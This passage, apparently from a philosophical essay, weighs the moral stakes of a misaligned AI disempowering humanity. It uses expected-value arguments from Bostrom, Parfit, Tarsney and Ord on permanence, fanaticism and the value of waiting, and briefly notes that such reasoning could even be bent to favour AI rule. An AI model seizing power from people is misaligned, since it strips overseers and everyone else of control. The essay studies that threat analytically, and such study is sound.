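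Bostrom leaves out future generations and says that a full assessment would have to consider them. If eight billion people each have 40 years left, they have 320 billion years of life between them. If eight billion people were alive at any time for the next million years, the total would be 25,000 times as large. Someone who counts those future lives equally will accept a long delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

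Disempowerment is a harder case than extinction because people would still be born afterwards. They would be different people from those born under human rule, since the takeover would affect who met whom and when they had children. If their lives were worth living, it is hard to say that the takeover harmed them, because they would never have existed without it. Parfit, who made this problem famous, concluded that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody in particular. Someone who rejects that conclusion can object to disempowerment on behalf of people now alive, but has trouble counting the loss to distant generations.

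### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Suppose a misaligned AI's rule has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting a million years, and otherwise lasts 20 years on average, like human misrule in the example. Its expected duration is about 120 years, and about 100 of those come from the 1 in 10,000 chance. A defender of the asymmetry could therefore give up the claim that AI rule would be permanent and still be right about expected value.

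Many people distrust this kind of reasoning and call it fanatical, because a small enough probability of a large enough outcome can outweigh anything else, including certain help for people who are suffering now. The same reasoning could also favor AI rule, since a tiny chance that an AI would give people a million years of excellent government could outweigh a near certainty of misrule.

Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health in poor countries. He deliberately assumes that the first would do little, raising humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by only about one in 50 trillion. If humanity later spreads through space, reducing existential risk still does more expected good as long as events that would cancel the benefit happen less than about once every 7,400 years. If humanity stays on Earth, they would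 have to happen less than about once every 80 million years. Allowing for uncertainty about these rates makes the case for reducing existential risk much stronger, but also more open to the charge of fanaticism.

The charge is less damaging to the asymmetry than to some other arguments about the far future. The one in 50 trillion figure is the probability attached to what a single donation might achieve. A society deciding whether to build an AI that could take over faces much larger probabilities, such as Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI. Even someone who ignores chances below one in a million would have to take that seriously.

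### What each view has to assume

Permanence decides the matter only if an AI's rule would be worse than the average of human rule, including its good periods. Rule better than Stalin's could still be worse than that average. People must also be likely to keep control for a long time if no AI takes over, and the years after the next few decades must count for a good deal. If only the next 50 years matter, permanence multiplies the harm by two to five in the examples here, and a mild AI could still compare well with a brutal government.

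The claim that permanence favours neither side is correct if people must choose once and cannot learn more. Suppose AI rule is worth +1 a period with probability 0.75 and −3 with probability 0.25. Its expected value is zero however long it lasts. But waiting a period to find out which value is right is worth 0.75 if people can then choose for one period, and more if the choice binds them for longer. Anyone indifferent to permanence must assume that people would learn almost nothing by waiting, or that waiting would be too dangerous.

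Those who expect an AI's rule to end have to say when it would end and who would take over. If it lasted 200 years on average, people could expect to spend about 44 of the next 50 years under it, which is hardly better for anyone alive today than permanent rule. Over a million years, a 200-year interruption would matter very little if people regained control afterwards. The view that AI rule would end is therefore most reassuring to those who care about the distant future.
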